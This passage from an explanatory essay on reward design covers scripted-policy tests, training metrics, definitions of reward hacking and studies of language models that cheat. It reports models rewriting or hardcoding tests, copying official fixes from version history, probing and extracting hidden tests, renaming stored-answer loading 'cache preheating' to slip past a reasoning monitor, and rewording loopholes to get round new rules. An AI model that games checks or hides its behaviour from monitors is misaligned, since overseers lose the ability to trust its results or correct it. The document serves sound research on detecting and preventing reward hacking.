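Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, describe a case where potential-based shaping produced the behaviour it should rule out. They study agents that must earn reward without breaking a safety rule. In one grid world, the agent earned a reward of 1 for each coloured square it entered and had to follow a rule about what to do after reaching a bomb square. A small automaton tracked how close the agent had come to breaking the rule.

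One of the learners, QL-λ, subtracts a multiple of a safety cost from its reward. Goodall and Belardinelli added a potential-based term to the cost and tried two potentials. The first gave higher values to automaton states closer to a violation, so each move toward one added a small cost. With this potential, QL-λ ended up with the safest possible policy and earned no reward. The second potential, which measured how many steps the automaton needed to get back to its starting state, improved both safety and reward.

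If the theorem's conditions held, the first potential could not have made inaction the best policy, so the collapse must have come from the learning process. Wiewiora's result suggests an explanation, though it is an inference. Penalizing the agent for approaching a violation is equivalent to starting with low value estimates for states near one, and an agent with low estimates may never visit those states to learn that it can pass through them safely. Goodall and Belardinelli themselves blame the method's sensitivity to the size of its penalties, which a change in the cost can easily disrupt.

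The potential that worked departs from the theorem because it assigns an infinite value to any state in which the agent has broken the rule. The comparison comes from a single grid world, and the first potential disrupted RECREG's own learner less, making it only somewhat unstable and leading it to a worse policy. Both potentials had the form that keeps an agent from gaining reward by looping, but only one helped the agent learn.

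## How can a designer detect the problem?

A designer can catch many faulty rewards before training by writing a few simple policies by hand and computing the reward each one earns. If a policy that never finishes the task earns more than one that sometimes does, the agent may well learn the one that never finishes.

### Scoring simple policies before training

For Wordle, four policies make a good start: repeating the first guess, doing nothing, guessing at random and playing competently. The table adds a fifth policy, a careless player that wins one game in five. The answer is STARE, and every player except the one that does nothing opens with STERN. The competent player then tries STARE and STORE in either order.

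The figures are illustrative and leave out the format term. They assume a random player who draws from 2,300 words and earns 0.2 in letter credit for each wrong guess, and a careless player who earns 0.4 for each wrong guess and wins only on the sixth.

| Policy | Games won | Credit for last guess only | Credit for every guess | Potential-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 100% | 1.42 | 2.52 | 1.42 |
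| Careless | 20% | 0.55 | 2.85 | 0.23 |
| Random | 0.2% | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.003 |
| Repeat STERN | 0% | 0.70 | 4.20 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward passes the test if it ranks the policies in the same order as the true objective, which here is the share of games won. Credit for the last guess fails because repeating STERN scores higher than both the careless and the random player. Credit for every guess fails more badly, because it ranks repetition first and the careless player above the competent one. Potential-based credit passes. The test doesn't show whether an agent will be able to learn from a reward, so a sparse reward would also pass.

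Without the careless and random players, credit for the last guess would have passed the test. The designer needs weak policies like these in the comparison because an untrained agent plays more like them than like an expert. Repeating the *first* guess can also be too easy a test. If the answer is STEAK and the agent opens with CRANE, repeating it earns only 0.2. A trained agent is more likely to repeat the best word it has found, so it's worth scripting that policy too and averaging over many answers.

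Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this kind of comparison into a single number:

(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and a person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement and −1 means the reverse order. If the person ranks by games won, credit for the last guess scores 0.53, credit for every guess scores 0.11, and potential-based credit scores 1. In one study, 11 practitioners chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to this score. The score treats all pairs alike, so a designer should still look at which pairs are reversed.

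Published rewards often fail even a two-policy test. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Of nine published rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash a higher return. The same paper then finds the success rate p at which driving and staying parked earn the same:

G(parked) = pG(success) + (1 − p)G(crash)

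where G is the return. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards favoured driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. In these rewards the safe action earns too little, whereas in Wordle it earns too much, but the same calculation finds both faults.

Doing nothing is the easiest policy to script, and it sometimes scores surprisingly well. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some customers ask for refunds that the agent should refuse, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise reports that an empty rollout passes 5 of 115 retail tasks. An agent trained on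 such tasks would earn reward for doing nothing.

Some training pipelines include a check of this kind. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes code that scores a dummy submission for each task and keeps the task only if its top milestone requires a better score than the dummy's. A dummy could still reach the lower milestones and earn partial credit, so a stricter check would compare its score with those too. In *SpecRL* (2026), a model writes formal specifications for programs. An empty statement such as "ensures true" passes verification and can outscore a serious attempt that fails, so the designers give empty statements a reward of 0.

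### Checking the untrained agent's own rollouts

Scripted policies test only faults the designer has thought of. Rollouts from the untrained agent show the ways it already fails, and the designer can check whether the reward favours any of them.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of three drawers, using a reward model that scores camera images. Before training, the reward averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, and 0.32 over all rollouts. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, so anyone watching only that rate would have thought the run was going well, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points.

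Their rule is that a type of failure becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the rollouts it competes with. This can be derived mathematically for weak training with a KL penalty. In the earlier Wordle example, repeating STERN earns 0.7 and the agent's new words average 0.39, so repeats should become more common under this rule.

The designer applies the rule by sorting the untrained agent's rollouts by outcome and comparing the average rewards. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 rollouts for this, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Their predictions were correct in all nine studies, and they made seven of them before training. However, the studies cover only two simulated tasks, and the check can't detect a failure that appears only later in training.

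Stored rollouts can also reveal where a reward stops distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. Kolavi (2026), in *How to turn a game into an RL environment*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to play GeoGuessr, a game in which the player looks around a street scene and guesses where in the world it is. The first version of the reward was

max(0, exp(−d/1492.7) − cost)

where d is the error in kilometres and the cost is a small charge for each action. When Kolavi scored 200 recorded games with it, 77 earned exactly 0. A miss of 3,324 km earned the same as a miss of 18,723 km. The replacement was

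min(1, 0.5exp(−d/1492.7) + 0.5exp(−d/5000)) × (1 − min(cost, 0.2))

Before the action penalty is applied, those two wrong guesses now receive rewards of about 0.31 and 0.01. The second exponential falls more slowly, so it still gives distant guesses different rewards, and multiplying by the penalty can't reduce them all to zero.

### Trial runs and a trap in the action loop

Kolavi's GeoGuessr agent can place pins on a map before it commits to an answer. Each pin returns the country and nearest city at that point, but not how close it is to the target. If pins had returned a distance, or even "warmer" and "colder", about twenty of them would have located the target to within metres, and the agent could have scored almost perfectly without looking at the street. Kolavi avoided this by giving the distance only once, after the final answer.

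The trap differs from credit for repetition because the pins themselves would earn nothing. Testing a scripted policy that searches the map with pins and ignores the images would still expose the trap.

Kolavi recommends three checks before a full run. The first is to open as many simultaneous sessions as training will need. Kolavi lost a run by skipping this check, because the environment allowed four sessions by default and the run needed eight.

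The second check is to play complete games without updating the model. It uncovered three bugs that each produced a reward of exactly 0. In one, the environment told the model it had 24 turns, but the training code stopped it after 12, so none of the six test games reached an answer. On a graph of average reward, the bug would have looked the same as a task that was too hard.

In the third check, the model trains repeatedly on two to four tasks. If its reward doesn't approach the maximum after it has seen each task a hundred times, the model can't do the tasks, the reward is wrong, or the code has a bug. A high reward isn't proof of success, because the model can also get one by exploiting a faulty reward, so the designer has to check how many of the tasks it solved.

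### What to log during training

Training code usually reports the average total reward, which can rise because the agent wins more games or because it collects more partial credit. A designer can tell the two apart by logging these figures separately:

- the true success rate, measured on tasks held back from training;
- the average of each reward component, before and after its weight;
- the share of distinct actions in each rollout;
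- the share of all-equal groups, and the reward at which they are equal.

In Wordle, the share of distinct actions is the number of different valid guesses divided by the number of turns. An agent that guesses six different valid words scores 1, and one that guesses STERN six times scores 0.17. Only valid guesses count, so an agent can't raise its score with gibberish. In other tasks some repeated actions are useful, so a good agent may score below 1. The designer can measure the share for the competent scripted policy and use that as the normal value.

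When every attempt in a group receives the same reward, the value of that reward shows whether the attempts all succeeded or all failed in the same way. If the reward includes small penalties or bonuses, the code should also count groups whose rewards are almost equal.

| Measure | Reward favours repetition | Lost exploration | Task beyond the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success | Flat or falling | Stops rising early | Near zero from the start |
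| Partial credit | Rises, then levels off | Flat or falling | Low, or rises without any successes |
| Distinct actions | Fall as partial credit rises | Fall without a gain in reward | May stay high |
| All-equal groups | Increase later, at a partial-credit value | Increase later, at any value | Common from the start, often at zero |

These patterns overlap, especially after a policy has become stuck, so the designer can also stop the agent where it usually repeats itself, make it choose something new, and compare the reward with what repeating earns. If its new words in the STERN position earn 0.39 on average, the reward favours repeating for an agent of that ability. If they earn 0.98, better actions are available and the agent has stopped trying them. If none of several hundred new attempts succeeds, the task is probably too hard for the current model.

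*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests a similar test for a single suspicious rollout. The designer edits it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, then scores both versions. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

### A higher score with worse behaviour

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTrainer*, describe a system in which a language model diagnoses training runs and proposes changes, while people approve each run. One run trained a 4-billion-parameter model to repair software bugs. Its main score was the percentage of valid attempts that passed hidden tests:

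| Measure | Earlier in training | Step 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Main score | 29.71 (step 75) | 33.28 |
| Average turns | 36–37 (step 75) | 76.3 |
| Rollouts over 70 turns | 7.8% (step 0) | 60.7% |
| Degenerate rollouts | 23 (step 0) | 194 |
| Average training reward | 0.59 (step 0) | 0.45 |

Their filter counts a rollout as degenerate if it meets any of three definitions:

- *abandonment*: at most 3 turns and no edit to the code;
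- *idle failure*: no edit and no reward for correctness;
- *Echo Trap*: more than 60 turns and no reward for correctness.

The last name comes from the collapse into repeated reasoning described earlier, but the definition covers any long rollout that earns no correctness reward, whether or not its reasoning repeats. The increase to 194 therefore isn't simply a result of the agent taking longer to succeed.

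Chen and colleagues rejected this version of the model and kept another that scored 31.49, almost two points lower. Whether that was the better choice depends on what would have happened next. The higher score came from only 77 test tasks and one training run. Each attempt also took twice as many turns as before, and the training reward was falling, two warning signs that the main score didn't show.

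The attempt to shorten rollouts caused a worse failure. In one version, the reward for correctness was multiplied by

1 − 0.3 × (turns taken)/(maximum turns)

Over 175 steps, the average correctness component of the reward rose from 0.83 to 0.91, while the share of bugs repaired fell from 24.7% to zero. The average number of turns fell from 36.5 to 1.0, and the share of groups with all-equal rewards rose from 27.3% to 97.4%. A similar run without the multiplier did not collapse.

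Chen and colleagues don't explain the high correctness reward, but it probably came from tests that the original program already passed. If so, an agent could earn about 0.9 by leaving the code unchanged. Running a scripted policy that stopped after one turn would have revealed this before training.

Even the measure of true success can be wrong. Another model in the same project appeared to repair 48.80% of bugs, but its command logs showed that it was finding the official repairs in the version history. With the history removed, it repaired 31.04%.

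### Narrow behaviour that works

Kolavi's GeoGuessr run also showed several warning signs. Turns per game fell from 6.7 to 1.1, the model stopped looking around, and its output shrank from 1,062 tokens to 66. It often gave the same coordinates for different scenes, such as the centre of Rome for scenes in Italy. It had apparently learned to name a plausible city at first sight, which looks much like a repeated safe action.

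Yet the agent's median error on 200 locations held back from training fell from 1,226 km to 662 km, and the share of countries it named correctly rose from 21% to 33%. Kolavi looked for leaked answers and memorised locations and found neither. The turn counts come from a test format slightly different from the one used in training, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the gain in accuracy is clear.

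Kolavi twice considered stopping the run because the model's choices had become less random and its updates erratic. A second run, with settings meant to prevent this, was steadier but gained only a fifth as much. Unusual training figures are therefore a reason to test a saved copy of the model before ending the run. Kolavi had also hoped the model would learn to search a scene for clues, but it didn't. Each look reduced the reward, so if careful looking was part of the true objective, the reward had left it out.

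### Varied text that ignores the task

A language model can also fail in the opposite way, by producing varied text that has little connection to the task. In Wordle, it might say in many different ways that it will try common letters, regardless of the colours the game has shown. Wang and colleagues call this *template collapse* in *RAGEN-2*. Entropy can miss it because it measures how much the responses to one prompt vary, without comparing responses across prompts.

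They separate the two kinds of variety with a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the prompt and Z is the model's reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety in the reasoning across prompts, H(Z | X) is the variety in the reasoning for the same prompt, and I(X; Z), the *mutual information*, measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts and four possible responses. If the model uses all four equally often for both prompts, H(Z | X) is 2 bits and the mutual information is 0. If it uses two responses equally often for one prompt and the other two equally often for the second, H(Z | X) drops to 1 bit and the mutual information rises to 1 bit. The responses to each prompt are then less varied, but they depend on the prompt.

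The researchers can't calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so they estimate it. For each piece of reasoning, they compute its probability under every prompt in the batch and check whether that probability is highest under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignored the prompt would match correctly about 1.6% of the time. In their runs, matching accuracy fell well before the success rate did. Across runs, their best estimate of mutual information correlated with success at 0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. The 0.39 correlation is modest, so the measure is useful as a warning but can't replace the success rate.

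To fix this, Wang and colleagues again filtered prompts by reward variance, usually keeping those with the highest variance until they accounted for 90% of the total. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate without and with filtering. MetaMathQA and Countdown are mathematics tasks, and Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
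|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% → 21.3% | 66.8% → 68.9% | 90.8% → 93.6% | 95.7% → 97.3% |
| GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1% → 11.7% | 23.2% → 23.8% | 91.2% → 92.6% | 96.5% → 97.9% |

Filtering helped most on Sokoban with PPO and did little where the model already succeeded more than 90% of the time. It also reduced the time per training step by 26 to 41% in one set of runs, because the algorithm updated on fewer groups. In a more direct test on Sokoban, the researchers trained a separate model on prompts from each quarter of the variance ranking. The model trained on the top quarter solved 21.1% of puzzles, compared with 11.0% for the bottom quarter.

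Filtering works poorly when all prompts have similar reward variance, because it then discards useful data. A designer can check for this on one batch by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' reward variances by their mean. The ratio was 1.16 and 1.29 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a Frozen Lake setting where filtering lowered success by 5 points. Filtering also can't correct a faulty reward, so a Wordle agent would keep repeating STERN, as it would if tied groups were discarded.

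## What does the repeated safe action show about reward hacking?

The boat that circled a lagoon and the bicycle that rode in circles are well-known examples of *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the reward it is given while failing the true objective. An agent may also repeat a safe action because learning stopped too early. This is a different fault from reward hacking, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

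### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward with a *proxy*, the reward the designer actually uses. They write J for the expected return of a policy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Changing from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no pair of policies meets both conditions, the rewards are *unhackable*. A pair that ties under either reward doesn't meet them.

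Two of the scripted Wordle policies show that letter credit for the last guess is hackable. The careless player wins 20% of games and earns 0.55 on average, while the policy that repeats STERN earns 0.70 without winning any games.

Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot never earns more for cleaning that is worth less. If it counts only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth twice as much. Leaving things out of a reward is safe here only if together they matter no more than any single thing the proxy counts. Letter credit has the opposite fault, since it counts something with no value in itself.

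### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Their main theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random, in any finite environment. Over that set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or to nearly deterministic ones, doesn't change this result.

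A reward can rank a set of policies correctly and still misrank mixtures of them. Potential-based credit combined with the Verifiers speed bonus ranked all five scripted Wordle policies correctly. Competent play earned 1.42 and won every game, while careless play earned 0.23 and won 20%. A policy that plays competently in 18% of games and does nothing in the rest would earn 0.26, more than the careless policy, but win only 18% of games.

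The careless player is 20% of the way from doing nothing to competent play when measured by wins, but only about 16% when measured by reward. A policy that plays competently in a share of games between those two figures, and does nothing in the rest, therefore earns more reward than the careless player but wins less often. The same construction works whenever two rewards give different figures for how far along a policy is. This argument covers policies that can decide at the start of a game how to play the rest of it. The result also holds for policies that randomise separately at each step, but the proof is longer.

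Without the speed bonus, potential-based credit would rank all policies in the same order as the true objective, so it would be unhackable. Potential-based shaping is safe in this strict sense if the reward it is added to is correct.

When the policies are limited to a finite list, there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. A reward can therefore pass a test on five scripted policies and still be hackable by a neural network, because the network can adopt any mixture of those policies.

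Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. It treats the mixture, which loses two extra games in a hundred, the same as the switch to STERN, which loses twenty. They suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold, and a threshold of five games in a hundred would separate the two cases. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, because training may never reach the policies involved.

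*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, used by Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. With the careless player as the reference, letter credit for the last guess is not hackable by this definition. The policy that earns the most from it also wins every game, and an agent that ends up repeating STERN has not found that policy.

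### Hacking or stalled learning

Whether repetition counts as hacking depends on what we compare it with. The table gives the average reward for three of the scripted policies:

| Reward | Repeat STERN | Careless play | Competent play | What repetition is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter credit for every guess | 4.20 | 2.85 | 2.52 | Hacking |
| Letter credit for the last guess | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.42 | Hacking compared with careless play, stalled learning compared with competent play |
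| Wins only | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | Stalled learning |

For the case in the first row, the designer has to change the reward. A better learning algorithm would make the problem worse, because it would find the loop sooner and might then learn to withhold an answer it knows until the last guess, which earns more reward.

In the last row, the reward is already correct, and the agent needs more exploration, easier starting positions or demonstrations. Adding partial credit might help the agent, but it could also introduce a new fault.

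The designer can address the problem with letter credit for the last guess by raising the reward for winning until even a careless player's new words are worth trying, or by training the agent on good games first so that its new words are better.

Skalse and colleagues designed their definition of reward hacking to account for the fact that training can't be relied on to find the best policy. They note that many recorded cases of reward hacking were not optimal even under the proxy reward, and that better optimisation often changes behaviour abruptly. In one standard running simulation, an agent trained with a stronger method learned to cartwheel, which scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A single improvement in optimisation could therefore move an agent from a mediocre loop to a worse one.

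### Does the agent seek the reward?

An agent that keeps guessing STERN may be seeking the 0.7 credit. Or training may have made the guess more probable after it earned credit, so that the agent now repeats it without aiming for credit.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues for the second reading for policy-gradient methods. Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens whatever led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. It can strengthen the aim of getting the button pressed only if the robot was already acting on that aim.

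Turner rejects the objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects them for high reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward, including rubbish in bins. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it did not produce animals that aim to do so.

Turner names reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards express what the designer ultimately values, and partial credit fits that description well. A designer who gives 0.7 for STERN is trying to move the policy in a useful direction, and doesn't think a near miss is worth more than half a win. The reward fails if it moves the policy toward repetition.

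*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern objects to Turner's essay because reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about whether reward is the target of the training algorithm or of the agent it trains. A policy-gradient algorithm raises expected reward by design, but the network it produces need not represent reward. An agent that predicts the reward of each action and picks the highest is closer to a reward seeker. Turner leaves open how pretraining changes the argument, which matters for language models because their pretraining data includes text about rewards and graders.

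### What happens when the credit is removed

Suppose the designer ends training and then removes the letter credit. The network doesn't change, and the reward never appeared in the agent's prompt, so on both readings the agent keeps guessing STERN. *Two notions of a goal* makes the general point that once training stops, an agent still acts but no longer learns.

The readings lead to different predictions if the agent can learn of the change. If the prompt announces that only wins now count, a reward-seeking agent has a reason to try new words, while a habit should mostly persist. With a language model, the result is still ambiguous, because the model may just be following instructions. Turner's definition suggests a sharper test, in which the agent chooses between credit without a win and a win without credit.

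In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) stopped rewarding a model for cheating after it had learned to cheat. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote code for small software projects whose tests it could pass without solving the task, for example by reading stored answers. The researchers repaired the tests in its training tasks and trained it for 80 more steps. Cheating on the repaired tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. After all 80 steps, the model still cheated in 85.7% of attempts on 120 other tasks with unrepaired tests.

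The rate fell to zero partly because an attempt counts as a hack only if it passes the tests, and the repaired tests reject it. The second figure is more informative. After eighty steps of training without reward for hacking, the behaviour was almost unchanged wherever it still worked. This could be a habit, or the model could be seeking reward and able to tell which tests it can still exploit. Counting failed attempts to cheat on repaired tasks would help to distinguish the two, since a habit should continue for a while after it stops earning reward.

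*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence about where exploits come from. The model is given an arithmetic puzzle and must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. A solution counts as a hack if the test passes but the arithmetic is wrong.

Only two of the eight models trained directly on this task learned to cheat. The researchers then gave the others preliminary training on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After that, most of the larger models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one with 7 billion parameters cheated in 96% of attempts. It nearly always rewrote the test, while a 3-billion-parameter model that had discovered cheating without examples always changed the target number. The 7-billion-parameter model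 barely cheated when the researchers removed the cheating examples from the preliminary training data.

The reinforcement reading predicts this, because an update can strengthen only what the policy already does at least occasionally. But the habit extended beyond the trick the model had practised. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the same model copied the answers to visible tests into its code. Of its solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% involved cheating before any of this training and 38% did after it. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the check. A policy with that disposition would act like a reward seeker in nearly every situation a designer is likely to test, even if it does not aim at reward.

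### Does a patch remove the cause or move it?

Lu and colleagues also compared several defences applied from the start of training. In some runs they penalised cheating, which they detected with a second language model or with a program that checked what the code had done. In others they dropped any task on which cheating had occurred, or repaired its tests and applied the same repair to similar tasks.

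| Defence | Cheating over training | Cheating on unrepaired new tasks | New tasks solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, monitor reads code only | 0.25% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, program checks what the code did | 0.14% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Drop affected tasks | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
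| Repair the tests | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

When the monitor read the model's reasoning, the model learned to disguise its cheating. It began to call loading stored answers "cache preheating", and after step 67 the monitor caught fewer than 1% of its hacks. The disguise stopped working when the reasoning and comments were removed, but the monitor then flagged 5.6% of valid solutions as cheating. Each row is a single training run, so the difference between the best penalty and the repairs is less certain than the difference between either of them and no defence.

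Dropping tasks failed because honest attempts at hard tasks rarely succeeded, a problem that Wordle also illustrates. As a result, cheating appeared 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. False alarms then removed many other tasks too, leaving only 5 of 256 by the end.

On their own, repairs made before training fixed only nine tasks, because the untrained model had not yet shown most of the exploits. New shortcuts appeared even after the researchers had locked down the test files. In one problem, the two sample inputs were 3 and 7, and the answer to both was 1. The model wrote a program that returned 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. Adding tests on which the model's own programs gave different answers reduced cheating on such tasks from 22.3% to 2.1%.

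Other studies have also found that the result depends on how the defence is designed. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that models can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Monitors that gave the model more to learn from suppressed hacking better, but models evaded them more often.

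*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studies counselling and creative writing tasks in which a learned model scores the answers. The researchers curbed the patterns this scorer favoured by adding penalties and updating them during training. Retraining the scorer on the discovered patterns did not prevent hacking. Retraining changed its accuracy on its own test set only from 78.5% to 78.6%, so a designer could not have detected the problem from that figure alone.

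In the most discouraging case, exploits kept changing form as they were patched. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models to earn points in simulated systems of rules, such as airline ticketing, and added a written rule against each loophole found. In five systems run for 100 rounds, scores peaked early but new loopholes kept appearing. Many later strategies used the old mechanism, reworded to satisfy the new rule. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. The training reward gave extra credit for beating the previous best score, so the set-up itself encouraged the model to keep looking for loopholes.

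A patch is more likely to last if it removes the gain from a whole class of behaviour. The potential-based bonus does this for Wordle, whereas a penalty on exact repeats leaves the gain in place. Lu and colleagues' repairs for software are closer to the potential-based bonus, but they have no equivalent of the theorem, and a new exploit may still appear outside the class they cover.

### Hacking that depends on knowing the grader

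An agent can learn to repeat STERN without representing how the game is scored. Recent language models, however, cheat in ways that make sense only if something is checking their work.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, described cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

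METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

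If a model solves three tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails three, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure, 50% when the cheating attempts are discarded, and 70% when cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be false. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. METR does not regard the estimates from any of the three methods as robust.

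The Wordle designer can measure success exactly by the share of games won, which is separate from the partial-credit reward and which the agent can raise only by winning. In METR's evaluation, however, the model attacked the same tests that were used to measure success.

Knowledge of the grader still doesn't show which interpretation of the agent is right. A model may look for hidden tests to get a high reward, or because it has learned that finding tests is a good way to finish programming tasks, and its submission would be the same in either case.

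Learning to cheat in this way may also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that altered, skipped or hardcoded unit tests caused some misaligned behaviour. The evaluation covered deception about tools, sabotage of oversight and the invention of impossible facts. The model learned from written examples of cheating, not from rewards, so the result doesn't show that an agent that happens on a loop during its own training would change in the same way. A network that knows only Wordle wouldn't be expected to, because it has no other behaviour for the habit to spread to.

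### What carries over from simple loops

The same break-even calculation applies to reward hacking. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments with penalties, a correct solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a detected hack earned 1 minus the penalty. With a penalty of 0.75, a detected hack still earned 0.25, so honest work earns more on average only if the model solves more than a quarter of its tasks, just as a new word earns more than STERN only for a player who wins often enough. With a penalty of 0.25, the model would have to solve more than three quarters. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more, and the largest also reduced it on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% of passing solutions.

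The same calculation explains why task difficulty affects hacking. A model that seldom solves a problem honestly gives up little reward by hacking instead. Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking, and in Lu and colleagues' experiments, cheating appeared first on the hard tasks.

Removing opportunities to cheat also works for more capable models, at least while the protection holds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that tighter file access and better-protected graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, with task success almost unchanged at about 83%. The experiment tested models that had already been trained, so it shows that they had fewer chances to cheat but provides little evidence about whether they would cheat elsewhere.

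Detection methods carry over less well from Wordle to language models. A designer can find a Wordle loop by counting distinct guesses, and the agent cannot hide it. A language model under a penalty can learn to hide what it is doing, as the "cache preheating" example shows. METR considered it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough to detect, and noted that OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning. If a later model showed far less of this misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to evade detection.
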